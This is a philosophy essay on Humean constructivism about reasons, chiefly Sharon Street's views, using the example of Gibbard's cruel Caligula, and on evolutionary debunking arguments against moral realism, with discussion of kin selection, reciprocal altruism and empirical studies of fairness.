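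Constitutivists who want to derive morality from agency face a problem whether they build little or much into their account of it. A *thin* account includes very little, perhaps only the ability to form plans and choose means to ends. It covers every creature that could take part in an argument about what to do, and it is hard to see how such a creature could reject its standards. But almost any goal is compatible with those standards. Kieran Setiya and others have argued that the built-in features of agency are too slight to yield substantive norms. A *thick* account includes more, such as concern for other agents, and so yields more norms. But it is then easier to describe a creature that plans, argues and keeps track of evidence but lacks the extra feature. Constitutivists can refuse to call that creature an agent, but this would not change how it behaves.

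Michael Bratman tries to get more from a thin account of agency while claiming less authority for it. He argues that the ability to make plans and stick to them also underlies people's ability to govern their own lives and to act together, so anyone who rejected the norms of planning would have to give up a great deal else. He accepts that these norms have authority only for people who have a reason to govern themselves. Few people would want to lose so much by rejecting the norms, but a person can follow them and still commit murder.

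Caligula meets the thin standard, and his own values give him good reason to keep meeting it. Unlike the shmagent, he has no wish to stop being an agent.

Velleman's account gives Caligula little further reason to change. He may be more intelligible than most people, since a single aim explains everything he does. If everyone around him found him baffling, he might find it harder to make sense of himself, which would give him some reason to fit in. But his victims understand him well enough to fear him, and he could fit in at court while torturing people in private.

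He also passes Katsafanas's first test, because he approves of what he does and knows exactly why he does it. The second aim may not apply to him, since he wants people to suffer and needn't want causing that suffering to be difficult. If it does apply, it gives him a reason to look for victims who will fight back.

Only Smith's account gives Caligula a reason to stop. It doesn't exclude him from agency, because actual agents can fall short of the ideal, so Smith would call him a bad agent in the way that a toaster that burns bread is a bad toaster. Caligula might ask why he should care about being a good one. Smith can answer, as Silverstein does, that reasons just are what an ideal agent would want us to act on, so Caligula already has the reason he is asking for. But Caligula can also dispute Smith's description of the ideal. Smith said that an agent's function is to know the world and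 realise its desires in it, and Caligula does both extremely well. He could become better informed and more effective, and so come closer to that ideal, without wanting to help anyone.

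## Values built from each agent's own standpoint

Humean constructivists think that every agent is committed to only very thin standards, and that everything else depends on what each agent already values. So they don't try to show that Caligula has a reason to help anyone. Street developed this view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), in her 2010 paper on what constructivism is, and in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*.

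### How a reason follows

Street holds that a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from that person's other value judgments together with the non-evaluative facts. Suppose that Ruth makes four judgments:

1. It is wrong to cause an animal great pain for the sake of a small benefit.
2. There is nothing wrong with boiling a lobster alive.
3. She should cook lobster for her family every New Year, as her father did.
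4. A family custom isn't worth keeping if it is cruel.

Ruth sees no conflict here because she thinks lobsters feel nothing. Suppose she is wrong, and a lobster dropped into boiling water is in agony for a minute or two. Her second judgment then conflicts with her first, since killing the lobster with a knife beforehand would be little trouble. She can do this and keep her third judgment. If there were no quicker way to kill a lobster, then by her fourth judgment she should give up the custom. So Ruth has a reason to kill lobsters before she boils them, and she already had it during the years when she boiled them alive.

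Victor also sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive and wants to keep up his father's custom, but he thinks only human pain matters. The same fact about lobsters conflicts with none of his judgments, so it gives him no reason to change. It would give someone who wanted animals to suffer a reason to boil more lobsters.

Victor could still be wrong by his own standards. If seeing someone kick a stray dog makes him furious, he probably cares about some animals' pain, and his judgment that only human pain matters doesn't fit the rest of what he thinks. Real people make thousands of such judgments, so it is usually hard to be sure that no argument could change their minds.

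Street also has to say which steps in this kind of reasoning are legitimate. Since she can't appeal to independent facts about good reasoning, she appeals to what it is to value anything at all. Her main example is taking the means to one's ends. Suppose a man says that he must see his dying brother tonight, that the last train is the only way to get there, and that he has no reason at all to catch it. We would doubt that he really thought he must go, or that he understood what he was saying. On Street's view, seeing a reason to take the necessary means is part of judging that one must pursue the end.

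People can still go wrong about means, because this rules out only mistakes they make while knowing the relevant facts and keeping them in mind. The man may not know that the last train leaves at nine, or he may know but avoid thinking about it because he is afraid of hospitals. Either way, he has a reason to catch the train and fails to recognise it.

### What "follows" means

Street gives the example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from within Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) object in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* that it doesn't follow. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself and her reasons. Her thinking ends in a plan to buy a calculator, not in a statement about what Ann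 has reason to do.

Someone could derive that statement by combining a general theory of valuing with the psychological facts about Ann. Street suggests something similar in a footnote about a stamp collector called Ben. This would be theoretical reasoning about Ann, which any observer could do, but constructivists wanted normative truth to come from practical reasoning.

Schwartz and Velasco therefore define "Ann ought to buy a calculator" as true if her attitudes, which they treat as a set of plans and beliefs, *practically entail* the plan to buy one. On one version of the definition, this means that Ann buys a calculator in every possible world in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans. Ann plans to count blades of grass, and she believes that she needs a calculator to do so and that she is able to buy one. She buys a calculator in every possible world in which those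 beliefs are true and she counts the grass, so she ought to buy one.

Attitudes rarely entail a plan so strictly. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, a long way to the north, could drive, hitchhike, take the bus or walk. Schwartz and Velasco suggest ranking these options by how well each satisfies her values and beliefs as a whole. If driving comes first, she ought to drive. She may still have *a* reason to start walking north, which is why they define "ought" rather than "has a reason".

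The definition uses Ann's beliefs, but Street's view requires it to use the facts. If Ruth's reasons depended on what she believed about lobsters, she would have had no reason to spare them until she learned that they feel pain. The strict version also fails when someone's plans conflict. Suppose Ann plans to spend all of Saturday counting grass and all of it at sea. She does both in no possible world, so it is trivially true that in every world where she does both, she also does anything we name, such as burning the grass. The definition then implies that she ought to burn the grass. Ranking her options avoids this result, but then we need to know what determines the ranking.

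### When a person's values conflict

Conflicts like Ann's are common, though usually less absurd. The woman wondering whether to give up her job to look after her father may care deeply about both. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) and its companion posts explain that Street allows for several outcomes. The woman may already have views about how much of one is worth giving up for the other, or one of her values may be more fundamental. If she would stop teaching once it no longer helped children, for instance, then helping people matters to her more fundamentally than teaching does. If neither settles the question, she faces a genuine dilemma, and neither choice is the correct one.

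A realist might say that Street gives up too early, since the woman feels sure there is an answer. But she may feel this because she hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from her values. Many realists also accept that some choices have no uniquely correct answer, so dilemmas alone don't count much against Street's view.

Scanlon raises a deeper problem in *The Appeal and Limits of Constructivism* (2012). He doubts that anyone can construct every truth about reasons, because any construction has to take some of those truths for granted. His own account of wrongness, for example, assumes that some considerations are good reasons for rejecting a principle. Ruth seems to face the same problem. Once she knows about the lobsters' pain, consistency requires her to change something, but more than one change would make her consistent. She could keep boiling lobsters alive and decide that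 animals' pain doesn't matter. To choose, she has to decide which of her judgments she has better reason to keep, which is itself a judgment about reasons.

Street can reply that Ruth never has to choose without any judgments to rely on. Her fourth judgment, about cruel customs, supports keeping the first, and so does her anger at people who hurt animals. She can question these judgments too, but she would do so by relying on other judgments. This would be a vicious regress only if the truth of a judgment had to come from some foundation. Street thinks a judgment is true because of how it relates to the rest, and none of them has to be true first.

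Scanlon still seems right that nobody constructs the rule connecting ends with means, or Street's formula itself, out of their own values. Street can reply that these aren't truths about what anyone should do, since they only describe what valuing and having a reason are. Her answer also leaves more open than Scanlon would like. If Ruth could reach two equally stable sets of judgments, one that protects lobsters and one that doesn't, then on Street's view neither is better.

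### Caligula's reasons

The same method gives an ugly result for Caligula. He has no values that conflict with his one aim, so every fact about what hurts people gives him a reason to hurt them that way. Street accepts this, and in Guardo's words, her view makes room for a Caligula "who has conclusive reasons to torture others for fun". On her view, Caligula actually has these reasons, in the same sense that a driver has a reason to slow down on ice, and he would be making a mistake if he let a victim go out of carelessness.

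This doesn't imply that anyone else has a reason to put up with him. It follows from almost everyone else's standpoint that they have conclusive reason to stop him, by force if necessary, and his victims have every reason to fight back. People can hate him and call him cruel without being mistaken. They also needn't give his reasons any weight, according to Humeans, who reject Korsgaard's view that one person's reasons automatically become another's.

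The philosopher Carla Bagnoli, who defends Kantian constructivism, objects that purely formal versions of the Humean view can't make sense of ethical judgments that claim universal authority. When people say that torture is wrong, they usually think this applies to the torturer whether or not he cares. A Humean constructivist can tell Gibbard's Caligula that she will stop him, but not that he has a reason to stop. If blaming someone involves thinking that he had reason to act differently, she can't blame him either. She can still blame most of the cruel people she is likely to meet, because they usually love somebody or resent being hurt themselves. Gibbard's Caligula lacks reasons to stop only because Gibbard described him that way, and the actual Roman emperor may well have had some.

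Realists may feel so certain that Caligula has a reason to stop that they take this result to refute Street's view. We shouldn't give up a near-certainty for a clever theory. But much of what people are certain of here is that the torture is horrible and that someone must end it, and Humeans agree. The realists' further claim, that Caligula has overlooked a reason, wouldn't protect his victims even if it were true, since he might recognise the reason and ignore it. This suggests that people could be just as determined to stop him without believing the further claim, so their determination isn't good evidence for it, though the claim may still be true.

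### Condemning Caligula from our own standpoint

Expressivists also do without independent value facts, but they don't have to agree that Caligula has reason to torture people. Street thinks Caligula's reasons depend on Caligula's own values. For an expressivist, someone who says "Caligula has a reason to stop" is expressing her own attitude about how to act in his position. In later work, Gibbard describes this attitude as a plan. The speaker can plan what to do if she were in Caligula's place, with all his desires, and her plan can be not to torture anyone. She therefore says that he has reason to stop. Caligula says that he doesn't, and they disagree as supporters of two incompatible plans do.

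Blackburn uses a similar idea to explain why people say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. He thinks that this is itself a moral judgment. When we imagine a world where people think it's fine to kick dogs for fun, we disapprove of the kicking because it hurts the dogs, whether or not the people there approve. A quasi-realist can therefore say, as a realist would, that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on our attitudes.

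In *Mind-Independence without the Mystery* (2011), Street argues that quasi-realists can't claim that normative truths are independent of what anyone thinks without taking on the realist's problems. People with quite different values can agree that there are such truths. If quasi-realists agree too, we can ask them how our values came to match those truths, given that natural selection and culture shaped our values. If they have no explanation, the match would be a lucky accident. If they reply that the truths aren't independent in a sense that raises this question, they no longer agree with everything the realist says.

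Blackburn replies that we can answer the question only by judging particular values. He is certain that happiness is better than misery, so whatever led him to think so must have pushed him towards the truth in that case. He says the same about sympathy with other people. He thinks Street is demanding a guarantee from a standpoint with no values, which is like demanding that people prove their senses reliable without using them.

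Street thinks the comparison with the senses fails. We can explain why creatures evolved to notice logs by saying that those who didn't tripped over them. This explanation works only if there were logs. Creatures who valued survival also did better, but they would have done so whether or not survival was valuable.

That difference is real, but it matters more for realists than for quasi-realists. Realists believe in a further fact, that survival is valuable, which isn't needed to explain our beliefs. Quasi-realists believe in no such fact, but they have to accept a weaker kind of independence than many people want. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take the independence of morality to be a claim *about* morality, not a moral claim, and that quasi-realists can't plausibly explain why so many people would be confused about this. A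 quasi-realist might answer that someone who says cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought is usually thinking about cruelty, and has no view about what kind of claim she is making.

Blackburn also argues that Street's charge applies to her own view. Street accepts that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do, so she too must think that some things would be wrong even if people thought otherwise. On her view, though, the truth about someone's reasons can differ from what that person thinks but not from what their values as a whole imply. So she doesn't need luck to explain why people's values roughly match those truths.

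Street's view commits her to a verdict on Caligula that quasi-realists can avoid. But Caligula can adopt the quasi-realist position too, by planning to torture people if he finds himself in our situation, and neither side can point to a mistake that the other would recognise. Bagnoli suggests that the idea of construction adds so little to the Humean view that expressivist terms might suit it better. Street and the quasi-realist could agree about everything Caligula wants and about the need to stop him, but they would still disagree about whether his standpoint or the speaker's determines what reasons he has.

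### Starting points nobody chose

If Ruth had grown up in Victor's family, she might have thought that only human pain matters. On Street's view, she would then have had no reason to spare lobsters. Critics object that this makes her values arbitrary, since nothing justifies starting with one set rather than another.

Street can answer that a value is arbitrary if nothing supports it, and that most of Ruth's values have support from her others. Nothing supports the whole set, but there is also no standpoint outside it from which anything could support it. People don't usually conclude that a friendship is worthless because the friends met by chance. Julia Driver, who defends a more ambitious Humean view, also argues that values can be contingent without being arbitrary in a damaging way.

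Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, adds that contingent values can be very hard to dislodge. He compares them to money and law, which exist only because of what people do and believe but can't be abolished by any individual. Someone who refuses to treat others as his equals still violates norms that they uphold, and they will blame him for it.

This shows that contingent values needn't be fragile, but slave-owning societies also had firm norms and blamed people who broke them. Maclure therefore turns to reflective equilibrium, with assisted dying as his example. Most people already accept that patients may refuse life-saving treatment and that doctors may sedate dying patients into a coma to relieve their pain. He thinks these judgments, together with a general belief in personal autonomy, help us decide whether doctors may also assist a patient in dying.

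Members of a slave-owning society could use the same method to condemn slavery if they thought, for example, that people deserve the fruits of their own work. Many slave owners probably did think something like this, and enslaved people had plenty of reason to resist regardless of what their owners thought. But if none of an owner's values conflicted with slavery, a Humean has to say that he had no reason to free anyone.

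### Whether constructivism is true from every standpoint

Street's theory also seems to be a claim about reasons. If such claims are true only from some standpoint, a realist could reply that constructivism isn't true from his own standpoint. According to Guardo, Street answers that constructivism, unlike other claims about reasons, follows from every possible standpoint. She thinks her evolutionary argument against realism would be sound for anyone who values anything.

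Guardo argues that Street can't say this, because she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief. Street's argument assumes that people should compare scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power, and accept whatever their other beliefs make very likely. By her own theory, these norms apply only to people whose standards of belief support them. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what her other beliefs make likely, but not when doing so would make her severely depressed. Shannon is peculiar, but she clearly has beliefs. If part of Street's argument would make Shannon severely depressed, Shannon has no reason to accept its conclusion.

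Guardo would keep constructivism about belief and give up the claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. He thinks this does little harm to Street's case, because actual realists accept ordinary scientific standards, so her argument can still work against them. There could be realists it would never persuade, but Street doesn't need to persuade every possible one.

The realist who says "not from my standpoint" still needs an answer. Guardo points out that if constructivism isn't itself a judgment about practical reasons, it could be true even though Shannon has no reason to believe it. This fits the reply to Scanlon that Street's formula describes what reasons are and doesn't tell anyone what to do. Street would then have to stop treating her theory itself as true from a standpoint, but she could consistently hold that all its claims about particular people's reasons are true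 from a standpoint.

### Looking for values in common

In her earlier papers, Street doesn't try to guarantee shared values. She thinks that if human beings have similar reasons, this is because they happen to have similar starting values and circumstances. Some philosophers with Humean sympathies hope for more than this contingent similarity.

Lenman starts from people who have to work out together how to live, a process he calls *co-deliberation*. They have different concerns, but they all want rules they can justify to each other. "I enjoy it" therefore fails as a defence of torture, because the victim has no reason to accept that defence. This resembles O'Neill's argument, except that Lenman doesn't claim that every rational agent must take part. Caligula, for example, has no wish to justify himself to anyone, so co-deliberation gives him no reason to restrain himself, though it gives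 others a shared ground for restraining him.

Driver tries to build on the fact that human beings evaluate things together. She follows Hume, who noticed that people correct for their own position when they praise and blame. If I call a man "my enemy", I am describing his relation to me, but if I call him "vicious", I expect others to agree, so I have to judge him from a point of view they can share. Driver thinks that people who talk to each other about morality have, in a phrase Bagnoli quotes, "a strong interest in being intelligible to each other". She also suggests that it may be psychologically necessary for social beings to treat another person's well-being as at least some reason to act.

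People who need to talk to each other have a reason to use words like "cruel" in the same way. But Caligula can understand what other people mean by "cruel", agree that it describes him, and carry on being cruel. Driver's suggestion about psychological necessity is stronger, because it would give every social being some reason to care about others. But if it is a claim about human psychology, it doesn't cover every possible agent who can talk to others. If it is part of the definition of a social being, Caligula may not be one.

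In *A Perfectionist Humean Constructivism* (2018), Dale Dorsey looks to human nature instead. He draws on Hume's idea that some judges are better placed than others. A man with a fever is a poor judge of flavours, and someone who has never heard music can't say much about a symphony. Dorsey similarly counts only evaluative judgments that people make in a "sound state", which requires some acquaintance with what they are judging.

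A standard based on human nature could count against Caligula if he is human and his values are a distortion of that nature, but it wouldn't apply to a creature of another kind with the same values. It also fits poorly with the reason for being a Humean, because if Caligula doesn't care whether he is a good example of a human being, the standard is as external to his values as the realist's facts. Being acquainted with pain doesn't help much by itself either, since an experienced torturer is better acquainted with it than most people are. Bagnoli thinks that Humean views like these recognise that some ethical judgments are meant to apply universally, but don't fully justify applying them that way.

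Street later explored a way to get universal values in *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016). She begins with the fact that each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love, and asks whether people can live in full awareness of this without becoming anxious or depressed, or trying to forget it. She explores the idea that every agent necessarily has this problem, because valuing something means being attached to what one can lose. The problem takes different forms for different people, such as the deaths of a mother's children or the stiffening of a pianist's hands. Drawing partly on Buddhism, Street speculates that the best solution may still be the same for everyone, and may involve taking up an ethical perspective on the world.

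This is close to the Kantian strategy she had criticised, since it involves looking for something every agent is committed to. But it doesn't require anyone to stand back from all their values at once. The problem arises for people who already love particular things, and that love gives them a reason to solve it. A universal solution would give Humeans shared values without any independent facts. It would also have to survive an objection like Guardo's, since agents with strange enough standards might not count the same thing as a solution.

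It's also not clear that every agent has the problem. Someone might want only to climb one mountain. Once they had climbed it, they would have nothing left to lose, because nobody can undo the climb. Caligula probably does have the problem, since he wants suffering to continue and both he and his victims will die. If the solution were to care about suffering wherever it occurs and want it to end, he would have a reason to change. But he could instead solve the problem by learning to accept that everything he values will pass, and go on torturing people.

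## How evolution shaped human values, and whether it tracked the truth

Street can accept any scientific account of how people came to have their starting values. She argues that realists can't, because natural selection explains many of those values, and the explanation doesn't seem to require independent truths about what is good.

Charles Darwin had already noticed how much our ancestry might have shaped our moral views. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he doubted that every social animal with our intelligence would acquire our moral sense. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought such creatures would still have a conscience but would feel guilty about different things.

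A realist might say that these bee-people would be mistaken to think it right to kill their brothers, or that life in a hive would make it right. A realist who says they would be mistaken needs a reason to think that our ancestry led us closer to the truth than theirs would have led them.

### The Darwinian dilemma

In her 2006 paper, Street turns this worry into an argument against realism:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which value judgments human beings make.
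2. If realism is true, some value truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes.
3. Realists must therefore either deny or assert a relation between the influence of selection and those truths.
4. If they deny it, our value judgments could be right only by coincidence, so most of them are probably wrong.
5. If they assert it, they have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise value truths.
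6. But that is a poor scientific explanation, because a rival explains the same judgments better without mentioning value truths.
7. So realists must accept either that we know very little about value or that their view conflicts with good science.

Street compares the fourth step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Someone who answered six yes-or-no questions about value by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. There are far more than six such questions, and many have more than two possible answers.

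She finds this sceptical result far-fetched, as most people would, because surely we are right that it's bad to break a leg. So she gives up realism and keeps our value judgments. Some realists instead challenge the fifth step by looking for a third factor that would explain both the value truths and our belief in them.

Richard Joyce published a related argument the same year in *The Evolution of Morality*. It covers only moral judgments, such as that cheating is wrong, whereas Street's argument covers every judgment about what anyone has reason to do. Joyce thinks natural selection gave people the concept of moral obligation. A man who sees only that cheating his partner will hurt him in the long run may give in to temptation, but he is more likely to resist if he thinks cheating is forbidden. This explanation works whether or not anything really is forbidden.

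Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* gives a version of Joyce's main comparison. Suppose you discover that you believe Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* only because you swallowed a pill. Proust may still have written it, but you are no longer entitled to your confidence. Joyce thinks we are in a similar position with our moral beliefs. Unlike Street, he doesn't try to save our moral knowledge by making moral truths depend on our attitudes.

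### Six judgments and their opposites

To support her first premise, Street lists six judgments that people make in almost every culture, then turns each one round.

| Common judgment | Its opposite |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
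| We owe more help to our own children than to strangers | We owe more help to strangers |
| If someone has treated you well, you have reason to treat them well | You have reason to harm them |
| Altruistic people deserve praise and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
| If someone has deliberately harmed you, you have reason to shun or punish them | You have reason to seek them out and reward them |

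A creature that made the judgments on the right would walk off cliffs and attack its own young, so it would leave few descendants. Street accepts that if people in most times and places had held those judgments most deeply, this would be powerful evidence against her premise, but we find that they held the ones on the left.

Natural selection can't have produced these judgments directly, because it works only on inherited traits, and nobody inherits the belief that one ought to return favours. Street therefore distinguishes *basic evaluative tendencies* from full value judgments, which require language and which people can step back from and question. A bird that feels some pull towards feeding its chicks has a simple evaluative tendency. A chimpanzee that experiences a threat to its infant as demanding a response has a more sophisticated one. Our ancestors had such tendencies long before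 anyone could put a reason into words. Street thinks that selection shaped the tendencies directly, and that the tendencies then influenced the judgments.

Street needs only the modest claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't their own, and the mothers soon mate with them. If men had felt that such killings were called for, and women hadn't held it against them, we would presumably judge infanticide differently. Street also imagines that we had evolved more like bonobos and felt that sex with many partners was called for in all sorts of situations. Or we might have been like social insects, devoted to the community and barely concerned with our own survival except where it was useful to others.

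These examples make the modest claim plausible, but they don't show how closely judgments follow inherited tendencies. Intelligent lions might have come to condemn the killing of cubs, much as some people have come to condemn their own prejudice against outsiders. Street admits that people can reject these tendencies. She also warns against assuming that every human trait is an adaptation, and says the details of her evolutionary account are speculative.

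### Relatives, partners and bees

It isn't obvious how selection could favour helping anyone else. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how a gene could spread by making its carriers help their relatives. According to what biologists now call *Hamilton's rule*, this happens when

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number the relative gains. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene through shared ancestry, which is 1/2 for a full sister and 1/8 for a first cousin.

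Suppose an animal that shares its food loses one offspring on average, and whoever eats the food gains three. If the recipient is a full sister, *r* × *B* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for sharing can spread. If the recipient is a cousin, *r* × *B* is only 0.375, so selection doesn't favor sharing. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread. This helps explain why people feel they owe more to close relatives than to distant ones.

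The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that male bees develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so every sperm cell from the same father is identical. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother. This gives them a 75% chance of sharing any given gene, compared with 50% for a mother and daughter. A worker can thus pass on more copies of her genes by raising a full sister than by raising a daughter. She has only a 25% chance of sharing a given gene with a brother, so Darwin's example of the duty to kill brothers was well chosen, although he knew nothing about genes.

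The arithmetic can't fully explain life in the hive. Queens usually mate with several males, and two sisters with different fathers have only a 25% chance of sharing a gene. If a queen used the sperm of two males equally, the average for sisters would fall to 50%, and raising sisters would have no advantage over raising daughters. Naked mole rats also live in colonies with a single breeding queen, even though their males have the usual two sets of chromosomes.

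People also help those who aren't related to them. Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how this could evolve through *reciprocal altruism*, in which animals help partners who are likely to help them later. Suppose again that an animal loses one unit by giving food and a hungry partner gains three. If the partner will return the favour with probability *w*, the giver can expect to get back 3*w*, so giving benefits it on average when *w* is more than 1/3. An animal that gives to everybody will lose out to cheats, so it does better to remember who has helped it, return their favours and avoid those who took food and gave nothing. This behaviour roughly matches the judgments about gratitude and punishment. If others are watching, a reputation for generosity can also attract partners.

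None of this is evidence about motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes *biological altruism*, which is helping others to reproduce, from *psychological altruism*, which is caring about their welfare for their own sake. A worker bee can be biologically altruistic without caring about anything. In humans, the same pressures may have favoured real affection, since a parent who loves a child doesn't have to work out whether each meal is worth providing.

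### What people inherit and what they learn

One way to look for genetic influence is to compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (2007), Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play a game for real money. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The researchers estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in which offers people refused, while growing up in the same family explained very little.

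Heritability concerns differences between people, so this result doesn't mean that genes supply 40% of anyone's sense of fairness. Genes explain why humans have two legs, but when someone has fewer, the cause is usually an accident or an illness. If selection had given everyone the same urge to protect their children, a twin study might find no genetic influence on it. This is why Street claims only that the basic tendencies varied genetically during much of our evolutionary history, perhaps until fairly recently. She expects present differences in people's full judgments to come mostly from culture and upbringing.

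We can learn more about what people have in common by comparing cultures. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, which left both children with none. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies tended to reject divisions that gave the other child more. Children in only three of the societies came to reject divisions that gave themselves more, and they did so at a later age. Resentment at getting less than someone else looks close to universal, but discomfort at getting more seems to depend heavily on where a child grows up.

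Some popular evidence for an inborn moral sense failed to replicate in a large study. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a puppet show in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed results from 567 infants, some of whom saw a control version without a climber. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance.

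The evidence from other animals is also open to dispute. Street thinks chimpanzees feel that a favour calls for one in return, and some researchers report that chimpanzees resent unequal treatment. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes mention the rival explanation that an ape that sees another get better food is only disappointed with the experimenter.

Street can accept a large role for learning. Her argument works for any cause that influenced our values widely enough, provided that the best account of how it did so doesn't mention truths about value. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that culture is such a cause. Beliefs can spread because they lead people to have more children (as a ban on contraception might), conquer their neighbours (as a duty to convert other tribes might) or run a better economy. The moral truth of such a belief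 needn't contribute to its success.

### Whether reflection has freed our values

However, culture also includes argument, and people sometimes change their values because they find a good reason to. FitzPatrick (2015) argues in *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism* that debunking arguments of this kind exaggerate what evolution explains. Biology can explain why we have certain emotions and capacities, but the claim that it explains the content of our moral beliefs, leaving no role for our grasp of moral truths, goes beyond the science. He also thinks this claim assumes that realism is false.

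McKay quotes FitzPatrick's example of the Taliban's treatment of girls. People who condemn this treatment can explain that it is cruel and demeaning and arbitrarily deprives the girls of central human goods. FitzPatrick thinks they believe it is wrong because they understand that these features make it wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compares moral reflection to physics and philosophy, where evolution gave us the brains we think with but didn't determine our conclusions. He criticizes the biologist E. O. Wilson for attributing moral reflection to our genes while exempting his own reasoning about biology.

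In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Evolution seems unable to explain this belief. Hamilton's rule can explain why people favour their relatives, and reciprocal altruism why they favour useful partners, but a parent who gave distant strangers as much as her own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that people came to accept the principle through reason, and that it survives the debunking of our more selfish judgments.

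Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But people can question some of their values only by relying on other values, as Ruth did when she learned about lobsters. If selection pushed all our starting judgments away from the truth, we would only be using some mistaken judgments to correct others.

Suppose Darwin's bee-people discussed ethics. One might persuade the others that it's wrong to kill a brother before he has mated, because this weakens the hive. They would have reasoned well and made their views more consistent. But they would have no reason to question whether the hive matters as much as they suppose unless some of their other values gave them one. McKay makes the same point with a scientist whose assistants have given him bad data, which he can't make accurate by thinking hard about it.

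The comparison with physics helps FitzPatrick less than it first appears to. Physicists also start from beliefs that evolution helped to shape, such as beliefs about solid objects and movement. But those beliefs were useful because they were roughly accurate, so physicists started with decent data. Realists need a similar reason to trust the judgments that moral reflection starts from.

FitzPatrick objects that this reply assumes what it should prove, that our moral beliefs were unreliable from the start. McKay answers that it assumes only that the inputs to reflection are probably misleading, and concludes that the outputs are too. This answer avoids circularity, but it depends heavily on the claim about the inputs. Even if selection favoured our starting judgments for reasons unconnected with their truth, many of them could still be true. McKay's answer is therefore only as strong as Street's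 case that this would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Her point about reflection also applies to the principle of equal importance. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. For that, we need judgments like "agony is bad", which have an obvious evolutionary explanation. People may also have reached the principle from judgments they already held. A woman who is sure that her own child's pain matters might find no relevant difference between her child and a stranger's. She has used reason to extend her concern, but the concern she started with is just what selection would have given her.

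In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, Shafer-Landau discusses Street's argument as it applies to morality. In later work, he suggests that we look for moral beliefs that had no selective advantage and rebuild from those. McKay replies that this replaces one problem with another. We trust our eyes and memories mainly because natural selection shaped them, so if neither biology nor culture selected for an ability to detect moral truth, it is hard to see why we would have one.

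One answer is that our ability to recognise value truths may be a by-product of some other capacity that selection favoured. People can do astrophysics, for example, even though doing it never helped our ancestors have more children. Street asks how that other capacity was related to value truths. If it had nothing to do with them, she thinks it would be as surprising for it to produce a specialised ability to detect them as for the human eye to be an accidental side effect of something else. Astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities to learn about our surroundings, which helped our ancestors survive. If moral knowledge similarly grew out of a simpler ability to recognise value, realists still have to explain why our ancestors had that ability.

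She may be wrong that the ability would have to be so specialised. If people can learn value truths through ordinary reasoning, as they learn mathematics, they need no moral sense comparable to sight. But they would still need some premises about value to reason from.

### Seeing value and being moved

In a letter that Street quotes, Derek Parfit suggests that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks. Street calls this kind of explanation the *tracking account*. On this account, people commonly think they should look after their children because it is true that they should, and ancestors who could recognise such truths had more descendants.

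Her alternative is the *adaptive link account*. Street thinks that value judgments link situations to useful responses, as simpler mechanisms do, but more flexibly and through conscious experience. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot pan, and a Venus flytrap closes when an insect lands on it. Similarly, a woman whose neighbour has helped her with the harvest feels that his help calls for something in return, so she helps him. Responding this way benefited her ancestors, whether or not they really owed anybody anything.

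Street gives three reasons for preferring her account. It is more parsimonious, because it explains the judgments without bringing in value truths.

It is also clearer. Knowing the truth isn't always useful to an animal. Most animals would gain nothing by detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and growing the necessary organs would take energy. So we can't assume that detecting truths about value would help an animal, and Street thinks realists have yet to explain how it would. A parent who feeds her children will tend to have more descendants even if there is no duty to feed them.

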